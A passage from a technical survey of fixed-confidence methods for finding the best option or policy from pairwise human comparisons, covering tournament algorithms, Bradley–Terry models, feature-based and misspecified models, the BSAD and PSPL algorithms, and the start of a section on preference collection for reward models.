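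If Δ is the smallest gap between any two of the N options, the expected number of comparisons is at most a constant times

(N/Δ²) × [ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ) + 1]

This matches the worst-case lower bound from the previous section up to a constant factor, except for the ln(1/Δ) term, which comes from the confidence bound used in each match. The paper proves that the lower bound holds even for an algorithm that knows Δ.

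A team that only wants to find the best option doesn't need the tree. In the paper's experiments, TG-ITE used 10 to 20 per cent more comparisons than an ordinary knockout among all the options. The tree makes the method work equally well from any starting champion, and the paper's algorithms for reducing regret rely on this.

The weakness of both versions is that Δ includes gaps between losing options. If two losing options are almost equal and happen to be paired, the algorithm may spend most of its comparisons on a match whose result is irrelevant. In one experiment, the winner's lead stayed at 0.30 while the smallest gap between the other options shrank. Each time that gap halved, TG-ITE needed about 4.6 times as many comparisons. If two losing options are exactly tied, a match between them may never end.

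TG-ITE also can't take advantage of strong opponents when the winner's own leads are small. In the matrix with W, X, Y and Z, W must win two matches in which it leads by only 0.01. With δ = 0.05, these two matches would take nearly 290,000 comparisons if the observed shares stayed at their true values, while comparing all pairs in rotation would take about 96.

Near-ties between losing options are no longer a problem if the team knows that the winner leads every rival by at least some amount g. The algorithm can then end each match after at most ln(4/δ′)/(2g²) comparisons, rounded up, where δ′ is the error allowance for that match, and keep whichever option has more wins. The winner still advances with the required probability, and it doesn't matter which of two losing options is eliminated. For example, an ordinary knockout among five model versions has four matches in three rounds. With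 g = 0.10 and an error allowance of 0.05/3 per match, each match takes at most 275 comparisons, so the whole test takes at most 1,100.

The team won't know the winner's lead, but it can set g to the smallest lead worth detecting, as with Bechhofer's indifference zone.

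## Choosing comparisons with a utility model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers about one pair are also evidence about other pairs. In the three-option example, a team that trusted the model could show that A is better than B by comparing each only with C.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Comparing A and B only through C would take many more comparisons than comparing them directly. Suppose the team spends half its comparisons on A against C and half on B against C. If A and B were tied, both would beat C equally often, and the probability that best fits the answers is 0.708, halfway between 0.75 and 0.667. Each indirect comparison supplies an average of 0.0042 units of evidence against this tie. A direct comparison of A with B supplies 0.0201, almost five times as much. With δ = 0.05, the team needs at least 629 indirect comparisons or 132 direct ones.

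Most of this difference arises because the indirect estimate comes from subtracting one estimate from another, each based on half the data, which makes its variance about four times as large. Lopsided comparisons also provide slightly less information about utilities than close ones.

The table shows how much the model helps under several ways of dividing the comparisons:

| Shares for A–B, A–C and B–C | Minimum assuming only a Condorcet winner | Minimum under Bradley–Terry |
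|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 395 | 278 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | impossible | 629 |
| 87%, 13%, 0% | 152 | 152 |
| 86.4%, 6.8%, 6.8% | 208 | 147 |

The third row contains the best shares from the section on lower bounds. They equalise the evidence against B and against C at 0.01745 units per comparison (the exact shares are 86.7 and 13.3 per cent). The Bradley–Terry model doesn't change this figure, because without B–C comparisons there is no indirect evidence about A against B. The best shares under the model replace about half of the A–C comparisons with B–C comparisons. The B–C comparisons still help to rule out C, and together with the remaining A–C comparisons they provide some evidence about A against B. The rate rises to 0.0180, which saves five comparisons.

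The utility model helps a fixed plan much more than an adaptive one. Suppose there are ten options: A, B and eight copies of C. Dividing the comparisons equally among all 45 pairs takes at least 5,922 comparisons if the team assumes only a Condorcet winner. Under Bradley–Terry it takes at least 1,362, because each copy of C provides another indirect comparison of A with B. Choosing comparisons adaptively takes at least 294 even without the model. Assuming utilities therefore partly substitutes for choosing comparisons well.

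### Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm

The best shares depend on the utilities, which the team doesn't know. The algorithm by Goldberger and Rudi learns both at the same time. It finds the top k options, so setting k = 1 finds the single best.

Its main simplification is the boundary pair, which consists of one option inside the top k and one outside. A different set of utilities can change the answer only if it reverses the order of at least one boundary pair, so the algorithm only has to rule out these reversals. With 100 options and k = 5, there are 475 boundary pairs, compared with about 75 million possible top fives. In the three-option example, the boundary pairs are A–B and A–C.

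In the game that determines the best shares, the adversary then only has to pick the boundary pair whose order is hardest to confirm. The designer still divides the comparisons among all pairs, including those that aren't boundary pairs. Solving this game after every answer would be slow, and pointless early on, when the estimates are still poor. The algorithm instead improves both players' strategies a little in each round:

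1. **Compare a pair.** The algorithm picks the pair that is furthest behind its target number of comparisons.
2. **Refit the utilities.** It finds the utilities that make all the answers so far most likely, and updates the top k and the boundary pairs.
3. **Check whether to stop**, using the test described below.
4. **Examine one boundary pair.** It draws a boundary pair at random and finds the utilities closest to the current fit that would tie the two options or reverse their order.
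5. **Update the designer.** Each pair's score increases by the evidence that one comparison of it would supply against those alternative utilities. The increase is larger if the adversary currently puts a lot of weight on the boundary pair drawn in step 4.
6. **Update the adversary.** The boundary pair's own score increases by the evidence that the current shares supply against reversing it. A high score means that the order is already easy to confirm, so the adversary turns to other pairs.

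The designer's new share for a pair is proportional to exp(μ × score), and the adversary's new weight to exp(−μ × score). The learning rate μ falls as t^(−0.2), where t is the number of comparisons so far. This slow decay matters because step 4 examines only one boundary pair at a time. With four options and k = 2, the hard question is whether the second or third option is better, but the first few draws may all concern the first and fourth. If μ falls too quickly, the algorithm recovers slowly from such a start. In Goldberger and Rudi's tests, exponents between 0.15 and 0.3 generally worked well.

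Step 1 uses a tracking method from Garivier and Kaufmann. To guard against unlucky early answers, the targets mix the designer's shares with an equal division among all pairs. After t comparisons, the equal division has a weight of t^(−1/3), which is 10 per cent after 1,000 comparisons and 1 per cent after a million.

### The stopping threshold

The stopping test applies the general likelihood-ratio rule to each boundary pair. Let Z be the amount by which the log-likelihood of the answers falls if the utilities have to tie or reverse the pair. The algorithm stops when the smallest Z among the boundary pairs is at least β. For the Bradley–Terry model,

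β = ln(1/δ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ̂‖² + (1/2) × ln det(I + L/(4λ))

Here ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of the squared fitted utilities, which the algorithm shifts so that they add up to zero. L is a matrix of comparison counts. The diagonal entry for an option is the number of comparisons that include it, and the entry for two different options is minus the number of times judges have compared them. The user can choose any positive value of λ before the run.

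The proof extends the mixture of gamblers from the section on stopping rules to include one gambler for every possible set of utilities. The starting money is spread among them according to a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ. Their combined fortune, measured against the true utilities, is a fair game however the algorithm chooses pairs. If the algorithm names a wrong option, the true utilities must reverse one of its boundary pairs, so the best fit explains the answers better than the true utilities do by at least β. Gamblers whose utilities are close to the best fit have then won enough to bring the combined fortune to at least 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the combined fortune reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the algorithm names a wrong option with probability at most δ.

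The second and third terms of β are there because the utilities aren't known in advance. The second is large when the fitted utilities are far from zero, because the gamblers there started with little money. The third grows with the amount of data, because fewer of the gamblers are consistent with a more precise fit.

In the three-option example, suppose the algorithm uses the best shares from the beginning, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the observed win rates equal the true ones. It then stops after about 415 comparisons, which is 2.8 times the minimum of 147. Two separate mixture tests, which don't use the utility model, needed only 364. When the algorithm stops, β is 7.5, of which ln(1/δ) contributes 3.0, the utilities 0.3 and the determinant 4.2.

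### Why the algorithm is asymptotically optimal

Goldberger and Rudi proved that

E[number of comparisons] / ln(1/δ) → 1/Γ* as δ → 0

where Γ* is the highest rate of evidence that any division of comparisons can achieve, 0.0180 in the example. The argument has four steps:

1. The equal part of the targets ensures that the algorithm compares every pair more and more often. The fitted utilities approach the true ones, and from some point on the boundary pairs are correct.
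2. Each player in the game does almost as well, on average, as with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a game of this type, the players' average strategies must then approach an equilibrium, so the actual shares come to supply evidence at rate Γ*.
3. The smallest Z therefore grows like Γ* × t, while β is ln(1/δ) plus terms that grow only with the logarithm of t. The two meet after roughly ln(1/δ)/Γ* comparisons.
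4. Runs in which the estimates stay poor for a long time are so rare that they don't affect the average in the limit.

The proof also assumes that utilities lie within known limits. This is a weak restriction, because limits of −5 and 5 allow preference probabilities as high as 0.99995.

The guaranteed convergence is slow. With the exponents used in the experiments, the proven upper bound on the relative excess over the minimum shrinks roughly like (ln(1/δ))^(−0.2). Halving this bound requires multiplying ln(1/δ) by 32, for example by lowering δ from 0.05 to about 10⁻⁴². The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little at the error rates a team would choose.

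### Where it wins and loses

Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations with δ = 0.01 and averaged each result over 100 runs. They varied the number of options with k fixed at 5, and varied k with the number of options fixed at 100. The baselines were two versions of SEEKS, which compares options with a pivot, and Active Ranking, which compares them with random opponents to estimate their Borda scores. Every algorithm returned the correct top k in every run, so they differed only in how many comparisons they used.

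With utilities drawn uniformly at random between −5 and 5, the new algorithm needed the fewest comparisons throughout. Adding options packs the utilities more tightly, so many pairs near the boundary have similar utilities. Allocating comparisons carefully seems to help most in this case.

**Equally spaced utilities.** In this experiment, neighbouring utilities differed by 0.1, so adding options widened the range instead. The new algorithm needed more comparisons as options were added, but SEEKS did not, and SEEKS eventually did better. Goldberger and Rudi also tested an oracle that knew the best shares in advance and used the same stopping test. Their algorithm stayed close to the oracle, but existing methods sometimes beat both. The oracle's shares were already the best possible, so the stopping test's threshold must be the problem.

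The threshold can be very loose. With 100 equally spaced utilities and λ = 1, ‖θ‖² is 833 and the second term of β is about 417, while ln(1/δ) is only 4.6. A smaller λ reduces the second term but raises the third. The extra terms matter relatively less as δ falls, and in a further simulation the new algorithm overtook its competitors once δ was small enough. Goldberger and Rudi call the threshold at moderate δ the algorithm's main weakness.

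The third kind of instance satisfied strong stochastic transitivity but didn't fit any set of utilities. The algorithm still used the Bradley–Terry likelihood and remained competitive, though the threshold again became loose as the number of options grew. It made no errors, which is encouraging, but its guarantee still doesn't cover such matrices. The loose threshold gives some protection against a slightly wrong model, and tightening it would reduce that protection.

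### Options described by features

So far each option has had its own utility, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of options. A stronger model describes each option by d known features and assumes that its utility is a weighted sum of them. The d weights are then the only unknowns, however many options there are.

Suppose a team can switch ten settings of a model on or off, which gives 1,024 versions. Each setting has a right position, and a version with one more setting right beats an otherwise identical version 60 per cent of the time. If the settings' effects on utility simply add up, the team only has to learn ten numbers. It can compare a random version with the one that reverses all ten settings, so that each answer gives information about every setting. The lower bound for this plan is about 170 comparisons with δ = 0.05. If the team ignored the settings and assumed only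 that a Condorcet winner exists, it would have to rule out 1,023 rivals separately, which takes at least 11,500 comparisons.

Losing options can remain useful under such a model, because a bad version may differ from another version in the setting the team is unsure about. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) notes the usefulness of losing options as a key difference from ordinary best-arm problems, where an algorithm can stop sampling an option once it has ruled it out.

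Gupta, Saha and Katariya (2021), in *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback*, studied this problem for judges who pick a favourite from K options. With K = 2, their choice model is Bradley–Terry. Their procedure stops when some option i satisfies, for every other option j,

estimated lead of i over j ≥ (8/κ) × √(d + ln(3N²t²/δ)) × u(i, j)

Here N is the number of options, which appears only inside the logarithm, and t is the number of queries. The factor u(i, j) measures how much uncertainty remains about the difference in utility between i and j after the chosen queries, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The constant κ reflects how much the judges' choices reveal about the weights.

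They proposed two ways of choosing queries. The static version repeatedly picks the options that most reduce the largest remaining u(i, j), without looking at the answers. The batch version plans each batch the same way, then drops clearly losing options and concentrates on the differences among the rest. It must discard data from earlier batches because the confidence bound holds only for queries fixed in advance.

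The static version needs at most on the order of d²/(KΔ²) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest utility gap between the best option and a rival. The lower bound, for cases with d options and independent features, is proportional to d/Δ² when all the gaps are equal. The two bounds match if the judge sees all the options at once (K = d), but they differ by a factor of about d/2 if the judge sees pairs (K = 2).

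In the experiments, the batch version needed up to 12 times fewer queries than a non-adaptive one. Gupta and colleagues also tested robustness by replacing the logistic noise with normal noise. With seven features and K = 3, random queries took about 181,000 rounds on average, the static version 167,000 and the batch version 24,000. The batch version still returned the correct option.

These figures are evidence that focusing on the leaders helps, but they can't be taken as stopping times with a 5 per cent error guarantee. The best of the eight options led the second by only 0.0001 in utility, so it would win 50.0025 per cent of their direct comparisons. The seven features placed no restriction on the differences in utility between eight options, so they couldn't reduce the number of queries needed. By the change-of-measure argument, any δ-correct procedure would need over a billion queries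 on average. The experiments could stop so early because they set κ to 0.5, whereas the theorem's assumption requires κ to be below 0.00001 for these options.

Later methods can adapt after every answer without discarding data. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Track-and-Stop to judges who can either compare two options or rate one, assuming that the same feature weights determine both kinds of answer. The algorithm decides which kind of question to ask next, and a variant also accounts for their costs. The stopping threshold is ln(1/δ) plus a correction that grows like d × ln t. For the 1,024 versions, the correction covers ten unknowns, whereas the corresponding term in Goldberger and Rudi's threshold would cover 1,023.

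Methods for single options can also handle comparisons. *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (2024) considers yes-or-no answers about one option at a time, but allows any question with finitely many possible answers. A comparison fits this framework if one treats the difference between two options' features as a single option. Gupta and colleagues used this conversion to test a competing method.

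### When the utility model is wrong

If the preference matrix doesn't fit the model, a procedure can return the wrong option far more often than δ allows, and its answer can depend on which pairs it compared.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.60, while B beats C with probability 0.90. A is the Condorcet winner, but no utilities can produce this matrix. If the team compares all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the likelihood-ratio test would stop after about 2,000 comparisons and return B in almost every run. The fit ranks A first if more than 60 per cent of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm would probably return A, since it concentrates on the closest pair, but their theorem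 doesn't guarantee this.

In the standard example, a much smaller error is enough to prevent any number of comparisons with C from showing that A is better than B. Suppose the team allows each preference probability to differ from its Bradley–Terry value by up to 3.5 percentage points. A could then beat C with probability 0.75 and B beat C with probability 0.667 even if A beat B only half the time. Utilities that give 0.724 for A–C, 0.696 for B–C and 0.534 for A–B are within 3.5 points of all three values.

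*Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for options with numerical scores. Its model allows each option's average score to differ from a weighted sum of its features by up to a limit ε. The minimum number of samples for an algorithm that is δ-correct for all such deviations depends on the ε set in advance, not on the actual deviation, so the algorithm can't be faster even when the scores fit the features perfectly. If ε is large enough, the features don't reduce this minimum at all, and an ε equal to the difference between the highest and lowest average scores is always large enough. A team therefore can't start with the feature model and rely on the data to show how far to trust it.

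When the utility model is slightly wrong, it is sometimes still possible to find an option close to the best. For numerical scores rather than comparisons, *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (2021) guarantees an option whose shortfall from the best is at most proportional to the model's error times √d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, √d is about 3, so an error that is harmless for any single option could lead to a noticeably worse choice.

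The utility model could realistically be wrong, since Gharat and colleagues found that the stronger assumptions often failed on votes about language models. With a small number of options, the team can guard against this by using the utility model to choose comparisons but applying a stopping rule that doesn't depend on it. The confidence-bound rule and the separate mixture tests are valid for any sampling rule, so with either one, a bad model can waste comparisons but can't raise the error rate above δ, provided that a Condorcet winner exists. For the 1,024 versions, this safeguard would take at least 11,500 comparisons, so the team would lose most of the savings from using features.

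## Identifying policies in tasks with several steps

In some tasks a policy makes a series of decisions. For example, a support assistant may ask a customer a question, read the reply and then choose what to do next. If the goal is to find the best of five finished versions of the assistant, the methods described so far still apply, because a judge can read a complete conversation from each of two versions and say which went better. Finding the best of all possible policies, including those nobody has built, is much harder.

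### Why listing the policies fails

Suppose each conversation has five steps. At every step the assistant is in one of ten states, such as "the customer is angry and hasn't given an order number", and chooses one of three actions. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, because customers react differently. Each conversation is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

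A deterministic policy sets one action for each state at each step. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are A^(SH) such policies, which is 3^50, or about 7 × 10²³, in this small example. In the three-option example, ruling out even the weak option took at least 20 comparisons, so a procedure that treated every policy as a separate option would need too many comparisons to be practical.

Choosing actions rather than whole policies leaves only 150 pairs to compare, three pairs of actions for each of the 50 combinations of state and step. But the value of an action depends on what the assistant does afterwards. The team also can't place the assistant in a chosen state and has to wait for a conversation to reach it. A state's visitation probability under a policy is the chance that the policy reaches that state at a given step. If no policy reaches a state with probability above 0.1,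 the team will see it in at most about one episode in ten.

### What is possible with numerical rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives a numerical reward after each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Fixed-confidence methods for this setting are a useful benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons.

Al Marjani and Proutiere derived a lower bound of the familiar form T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ). In these tasks, each sample provides evidence about the next state as well as the reward. They proved that the current best policy can stop being the best only if changing its action in some single state would improve it, so the alternatives can be examined one action at a time. The best division of samples is still hard to compute, because averaging two tasks in which an action is best can produce a task in which it isn't. This can't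 happen when the options are single choices with numerical scores. Their algorithm therefore tracks a simpler division that is only nearly optimal.

That work assumes a simulator that can start from any state. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) drops this assumption, so the shares in its lower bound must be ones that some policy could produce. Its algorithm, PIPS, finds the best policy for its current estimates, then draws random tasks consistent with the data until it finds one in which a different policy would be best. It uses that task to direct further exploration. PIPS does not need to list the policies, and it attains the lower bound as δ goes to zero. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) sets the easier goal of finding a policy whose expected reward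 reaches a given threshold or reporting that none exists.

These methods can't be applied directly to human comparisons. A judge who prefers one conversation to another gives a single answer about all five steps, and that answer doesn't show which action made the preferred conversation better, or by how much.

### When the better action loses most comparisons

Losing the size of the difference can change which action looks best. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a small task in which rewards range from 0 to D. Take D = 10 and suppose there are two actions:

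- the safe action always earns 1;
- the risky action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.9 otherwise.

The risky action has the higher expected reward, 1.81. But a judge who sees one trajectory from each action and always recognises the better one prefers the safe action 90 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.05, the mixture rule would choose the safe action after about 13 comparisons. More comparisons would only strengthen the evidence for this choice.

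The procedure correctly identifies the safe action as the Condorcet winner. That action is the right choice if the aim is to give users the result they would prefer most often. Zhang and colleagues instead want the action with the highest average reward, so they show the judge M trajectories from each action and ask which batch has the higher average.

In this example, with batches of up to 90, the risky batch wins whenever it contains at least one reward of 10, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^M for batches of size M. The number of answers needed is again roughly proportional to 1/gap². Each answer requires 2M trajectories, so the number of trajectories is roughly proportional to M/gap².

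| Batch size M | Probability that the risky action wins | 1/gap² | M/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | wrong action wins | wrong action wins |
| 4 | 0.34 | wrong action wins | wrong action wins |
| 7 | 0.52 | 2,123 | 14,900 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 44 | 437 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 5.7 | 136 |
| 1,220 | almost 1 | 4.0 | 4,880 |

Seven is the smallest batch size that makes the risky action the winner, but a batch of 24 needs the fewest trajectories. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in any task, it is enough to have

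M ≥ 8D²/v²

where v is the smallest difference in expected reward between the best action and another action in the same state. Here v is 0.81, so the formula requires a batch of 1,220. It is so cautious because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the rewards. It also asks for more than a bare majority, since it makes the better action win at least 98 per cent of the time. The same inequality guarantees a majority with batches of 212.

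### BSAD step by step

Zhang and colleagues use batches in an algorithm called Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD). It finds the best action for each state, working back from the last step to the first. This order lets the algorithm judge actions separately. At the last step, no later actions affect the result. At each earlier step, the algorithm has already found good actions for the rest of the episode, so a comparison shows the effect of the action being tested.

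While BSAD is working on step l, it repeats the following:

1. **Travel to step l.** For steps 1 to l − 1, choose the actions that seem most likely to lead to rarely visited states at step l. This part uses no human answers. Each action has a score that starts high and falls as the algorithm gets to know the states it leads to.
2. **Choose two actions to compare.** In the state the episode has reached, the first is a random choice among the actions that could still beat all the others, given their confidence intervals. The second is the action with the highest upper confidence bound against the first.
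3. **Collect two batches.** Take the first action on M visits to the state and the second on the next M. After either action, finish the episode using the actions already found for later steps.
4. **Ask the judge** which batch has the higher average reward, counting only what happened from step l onwards.
5. **Check whether to stop.** A state is settled when one action has clearly beaten every other action. When all the states at step l are settled, move back to step l − 1.

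The rule for choosing pairs comes from RUCB, an earlier algorithm for single choices. The stopping test is the confidence-bound rule from the section on stopping rules, applied separately in each state.

In the support example, BSAD would first learn how to close a conversation in each of the ten possible final states. It would then test the three actions at step 4, always closing the conversation in the best way it had found.

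The proof that BSAD returns the best policy follows the same order. If the actions chosen for later steps are correct, the comparisons at the current step measure the right probabilities, and the confidence intervals apply. The algorithm divides the error allowance among all steps, states and pairs of actions, so the total error probability is at most a constant times δ. To bound it by δ itself, a team would have to work out a constant in the confidence intervals that the paper only requires to be "large enough".

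### The bound on the number of episodes

If M is large enough for the best action to win in every state, the number of episodes is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

sum over steps h of [S × A³ × h² × M × ln(1/δ)] / [smallest value of (gap × reach)²]

The gap here is between a batch from the best action and a batch from another action. The reach of a state is the highest probability of visiting it under any policy. The smallest value is taken over all states and losing actions at step h.

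The expression combines two bounds:

- Settling one state takes about A² × ln(1/δ)/gap² answers. The factor A² is there because the algorithm may compare every pair of actions. Each answer takes 2M visits to the state.
- Getting enough visits to every state multiplies the number of episodes by S × A × h²/reach².

The bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. In the support example, increasing the number of steps from five to ten would multiply the bound by seven, while the number of policies would rise from 3^50 to 3^100.

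A single rarely visited state can dominate the bound, because BSAD must find the best action in every state at one step before it moves to the previous step. If the state's reach is 0.1, the factor 1/reach² is 100, even though a policy chosen to reach that state would do so in one episode in ten. The state counts even if the best policy would never visit it. For example, BSAD has to find the best reply to a customer whom the assistant has just insulted. If a listed state can't be reached at some step, the algorithm never leaves that step, so a team would need a separate list of reachable states for each step.

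Zhang and colleagues compare this result with those of three other methods. MOCA is an elimination method for numerical rewards. PEPS, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, also learns from comparisons without a reward model, but it explores for a fixed number of episodes. PEPS assumes that a Condorcet winner exists and that the stochastic triangle inequality holds. P2R converts comparisons into estimated rewards, which it passes to an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as Q-learning.

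| Method | Feedback | Policy returned | Main terms of the bound on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Rewards | Best | H³SA ln(1/δ) / (v² × reach) |
| PEPS | Comparisons | Within ε of the best | H²S²A ln(1/δ)/ε² + S⁴H³ ln³(1/δ)/ε |
| P2R with Q-learning | Comparisons | Within ε of the best | H⁴SA ln(1/δ)/ε² |
| BSAD | Comparisons of batches | Best | H³SA³M ln(1/δ) / (gap × reach)² |

With the batch size from Zhang and colleagues' formula, the gap is close to one half and M is proportional to D²/v². The BSAD bound then depends on 1/v², as the MOCA bound does. They conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than learning from rewards. However, the BSAD bound is still considerably larger for tasks with many actions or hard-to-reach states, because it has extra factors of D² and A²/reach.

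### Experiments with BSAD

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on the task with the safe and risky actions, again with D = 10 but now with two possible starting states. With batches of 2 or 4, it chose the worse policy, as expected from the table of batch sizes. With larger batches it found the best policy, and the number of episodes fell and then rose as the batches grew.

BSAD also did better than a batched version of PEPS at every exploration length tested. Its results nearly matched those of Q-learning, which used the actual rewards. BSAD learned faster than P2R and REGIME, a method that explores first, then fits a reward model and trains a policy on it. Average computing times were 171 milliseconds for BSAD, 179 for PEPS, 1,090 for Q-learning, 4,614 for REGIME and 5,898 for P2R.

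This experiment tests the batch size well but everything else poorly. The second step has only one available action, so the experiment doesn't show how well the backward search works over a series of decisions. The judge was a program that always identified the better batch. The computing times don't measure human effort, which would probably be the main cost for a team that uses paid judges.

### How far the assumptions hold

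The theorem assumes that the judge always picks the batch with the higher average, however small the difference. A person might instead judge each batch by its typical trajectory, and would then still choose the safe action.

Random errors by the judge can make the risky action win even without batches. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards as utilities. When comparing single trajectories, the judge nearly always prefers a reward of 10 but chooses between 0.9 and 1 almost at random, so the risky action wins 53 per cent of comparisons. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the judge would tell 9 from 10 more reliably than 0.9 from 1, and the risky action would win only 34 per cent.

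Random errors also make large batches less useful. With batches of 1,220, the averages are close to 1.81 and 1, and a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the better batch 69 per cent of the time rather than almost always, so the team would need about seven times as many answers. The gap also shrinks in proportion to v when v is small, so halving v would multiply the bound by about 16 instead of 4 with the batch size from the formula. Zhang and colleagues note that redefining the gap can extend the theorem to other kinds of judge, but the claim that human feedback is almost as good as rewards depends on judges who don't make such errors.

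The right batch size M depends on v, which the team doesn't know before the experiment. If M is too small, BSAD can stop with high confidence and return the wrong policy, and the team couldn't detect the mistake from the answers. If M is too large, most of the trajectories are unnecessary. A team could set v to the smallest difference worth detecting, but the theorem doesn't cover actions that are closer than that, and small losses at each step could add up over an episode.

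The bound counts episodes, but BSAD collects only one answer per 2M visits to a state. In the support example, suppose M is 24, every gap is 0.42, every reach is 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Before constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about 24 million episodes, while settling all 50 combinations of state and step takes about 7,600 answers. As written, the algorithm keeps collecting answers about settled states until every state at that step is settled, but a team could skip those questions without affecting the guarantee.

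Each answer still takes a lot of work because the judge has to read 48 partial conversations. The 7,600 answers would require reading about 370,000. Smaller batches make each answer easier but require more answers, and batches smaller than seven would lead to the wrong action being selected in the example with safe and risky actions.

BSAD requires many visits to exactly the same state. This is realistic in a small game or a support system with ten categories, but in an open conversation with a language model, the state is everything written so far, which will hardly ever recur. BSAD also requires that the best way to continue from a state not depend on how the episode got there.

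### PSPL: two samples, two trajectories, one preference

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of rewards to avoid having to settle every state. It applies the feature model of the previous section to whole trajectories, with rewards in place of utilities. The feature weights and the probabilities of moving from one state to another are both unknown.

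Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) starts from an existing set of comparisons, the offline data. The rater who produced them may be imperfect in two ways. The parameter β describes how consistently the rater chooses. At β = 0 the answers are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the trajectory with the higher score. The parameter λ describes how close the rater's weights are to the true ones. PSPL then uses Bayes' rule to combine the offline data with initial assumptions into a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown weights and transitions.

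PSPL then collects new comparisons, one per round:

1. Draw two complete descriptions of the task from the posterior, each with its own weights and transition probabilities.
2. Calculate the best policy for each description.
3. Run each policy once to produce two trajectories.
4. Ask the rater which trajectory is better, and update the posterior.

After K rounds, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable description of the task. The two sampled policies differ only where the data leave the best choice uncertain, so the comparisons concentrate on policies that might still be best. Dueling posterior sampling, an earlier method by Novoseller and colleagues (2020), also uses one preference between two trajectories per round, but it is designed to keep total regret low over all rounds rather than to find a good final policy.

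The exact posterior is hard to compute, so the practical version approximates each draw from it. It leaves out each offline comparison with probability 40 per cent and each new one with probability 25 per cent, adds noise to the initial assumptions and finds the best fit to the remaining comparisons. Repeating this with different random choices gives the second draw.

### What the PSPL theorem bounds

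The theorem concerns simple regret, which is the expected difference in reward between the best policy and the one PSPL returns. With probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, it is at most proportional to

√(δ₂ × S² × A × H³ / K)

up to logarithmic factors. Here δ₂ is a limit on the chance that a policy based only on the offline data isn't the best one. For a given set of offline data, halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

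In the support example, suppose the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, δ₁ is 0.05 and the offline data are useless, so that δ₂ = 1. After 10,000 rounds, the full formula gives an upper bound of 8.2 on the regret, which is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed 5. The bound falls to 0.5 after about 3.7 million rounds.

The theorem overstates how much offline data reduce these numbers, because its proof treats every offline comparison as evidence about every state on the best policy's path. Suppose the rater's error rate under the formula is at most 20 per cent and there are 1,000 offline comparisons. Then δ₂ is below 10⁻⁵⁵, and the theorem implies practically zero regret after one new comparison, even in a task with a million states. But 1,000 comparisons of five-step trajectories can visit at most 10,000 of those states.

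A sign in the formula for the rater's error rate also seems to be reversed, which would make less knowledgeable raters look more accurate. The proof seems to leave out the error from not knowing the rewards, which the comparisons are meant to reveal. The theorem is therefore weak evidence for PSPL, and the experiments matter more.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would not make PSPL δ-correct. The user chooses K in advance, and PSPL has no rule for stopping when the evidence is strong enough. The probability 1 − 3δ₁ applies to the bound on regret, not to the choice of the best policy. A regret bound limits the probability of a wrong choice only if the team knows how much worse the other policies are, which it usually won't. For example, if the expected regret is at most 0.01 and every other policy is worse by at least 0.2, the probability of returning a wrong one is at most 5 per cent.

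A team that needs a guarantee could use PSPL to produce a few candidate policies, then choose among them by running a δ-correct procedure on new episodes. The error limit would cover that choice but not the chance that PSPL missed a better policy.

### Experiments with PSPL

Agnihotri and colleagues first tested the practical version on two standard simulated tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with five runs per setting. Regret fell as the offline rater became more consistent or more knowledgeable, and as offline data increased. More data helped substantially even with a mediocre rater (β = 5). With 1,000 offline comparisons, β = 10 and λ = 50, PSPL had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and LPbRL, a method based on optimistic estimates. PSPL kept this advantage when they gave it the wrong values of β or λ. The comparison with LPbRL is less informative because LPbRL received no offline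 data.

They also applied PSPL to image generation, treating the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture as one trajectory. The offline data were 50,000 human preferences from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of over 500,000 comparisons. PSPL's images scored higher than those from dueling posterior sampling, and it took 3.73 hours to train, compared with 3.52 for dueling posterior sampling.

People supplied only the offline preferences in this test. A combination of two automatic scoring models gave the new answers and also graded the final images. The experiment therefore shows that PSPL can learn which images a consistent scoring program scores higher. It ran for 100,000 rounds on each group of similar prompts, with one answer per round, which would be a very large number of questions to ask human judges.

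## Active comparisons and passive data for reward models

To collect comparisons for a reward model, developers usually draw prompts at random from a pool and have annotators judge every pair of answers, as Das, Chakraborty and colleagues explain in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024). This passive collection differs from best-option identification in almost every respect:

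| | Best-option identification | Passive collection for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Which of several options wins | A score for any answer to any prompt |
| Who picks the pairs | An algorithm, using earlier answers | The developers, before collection starts |
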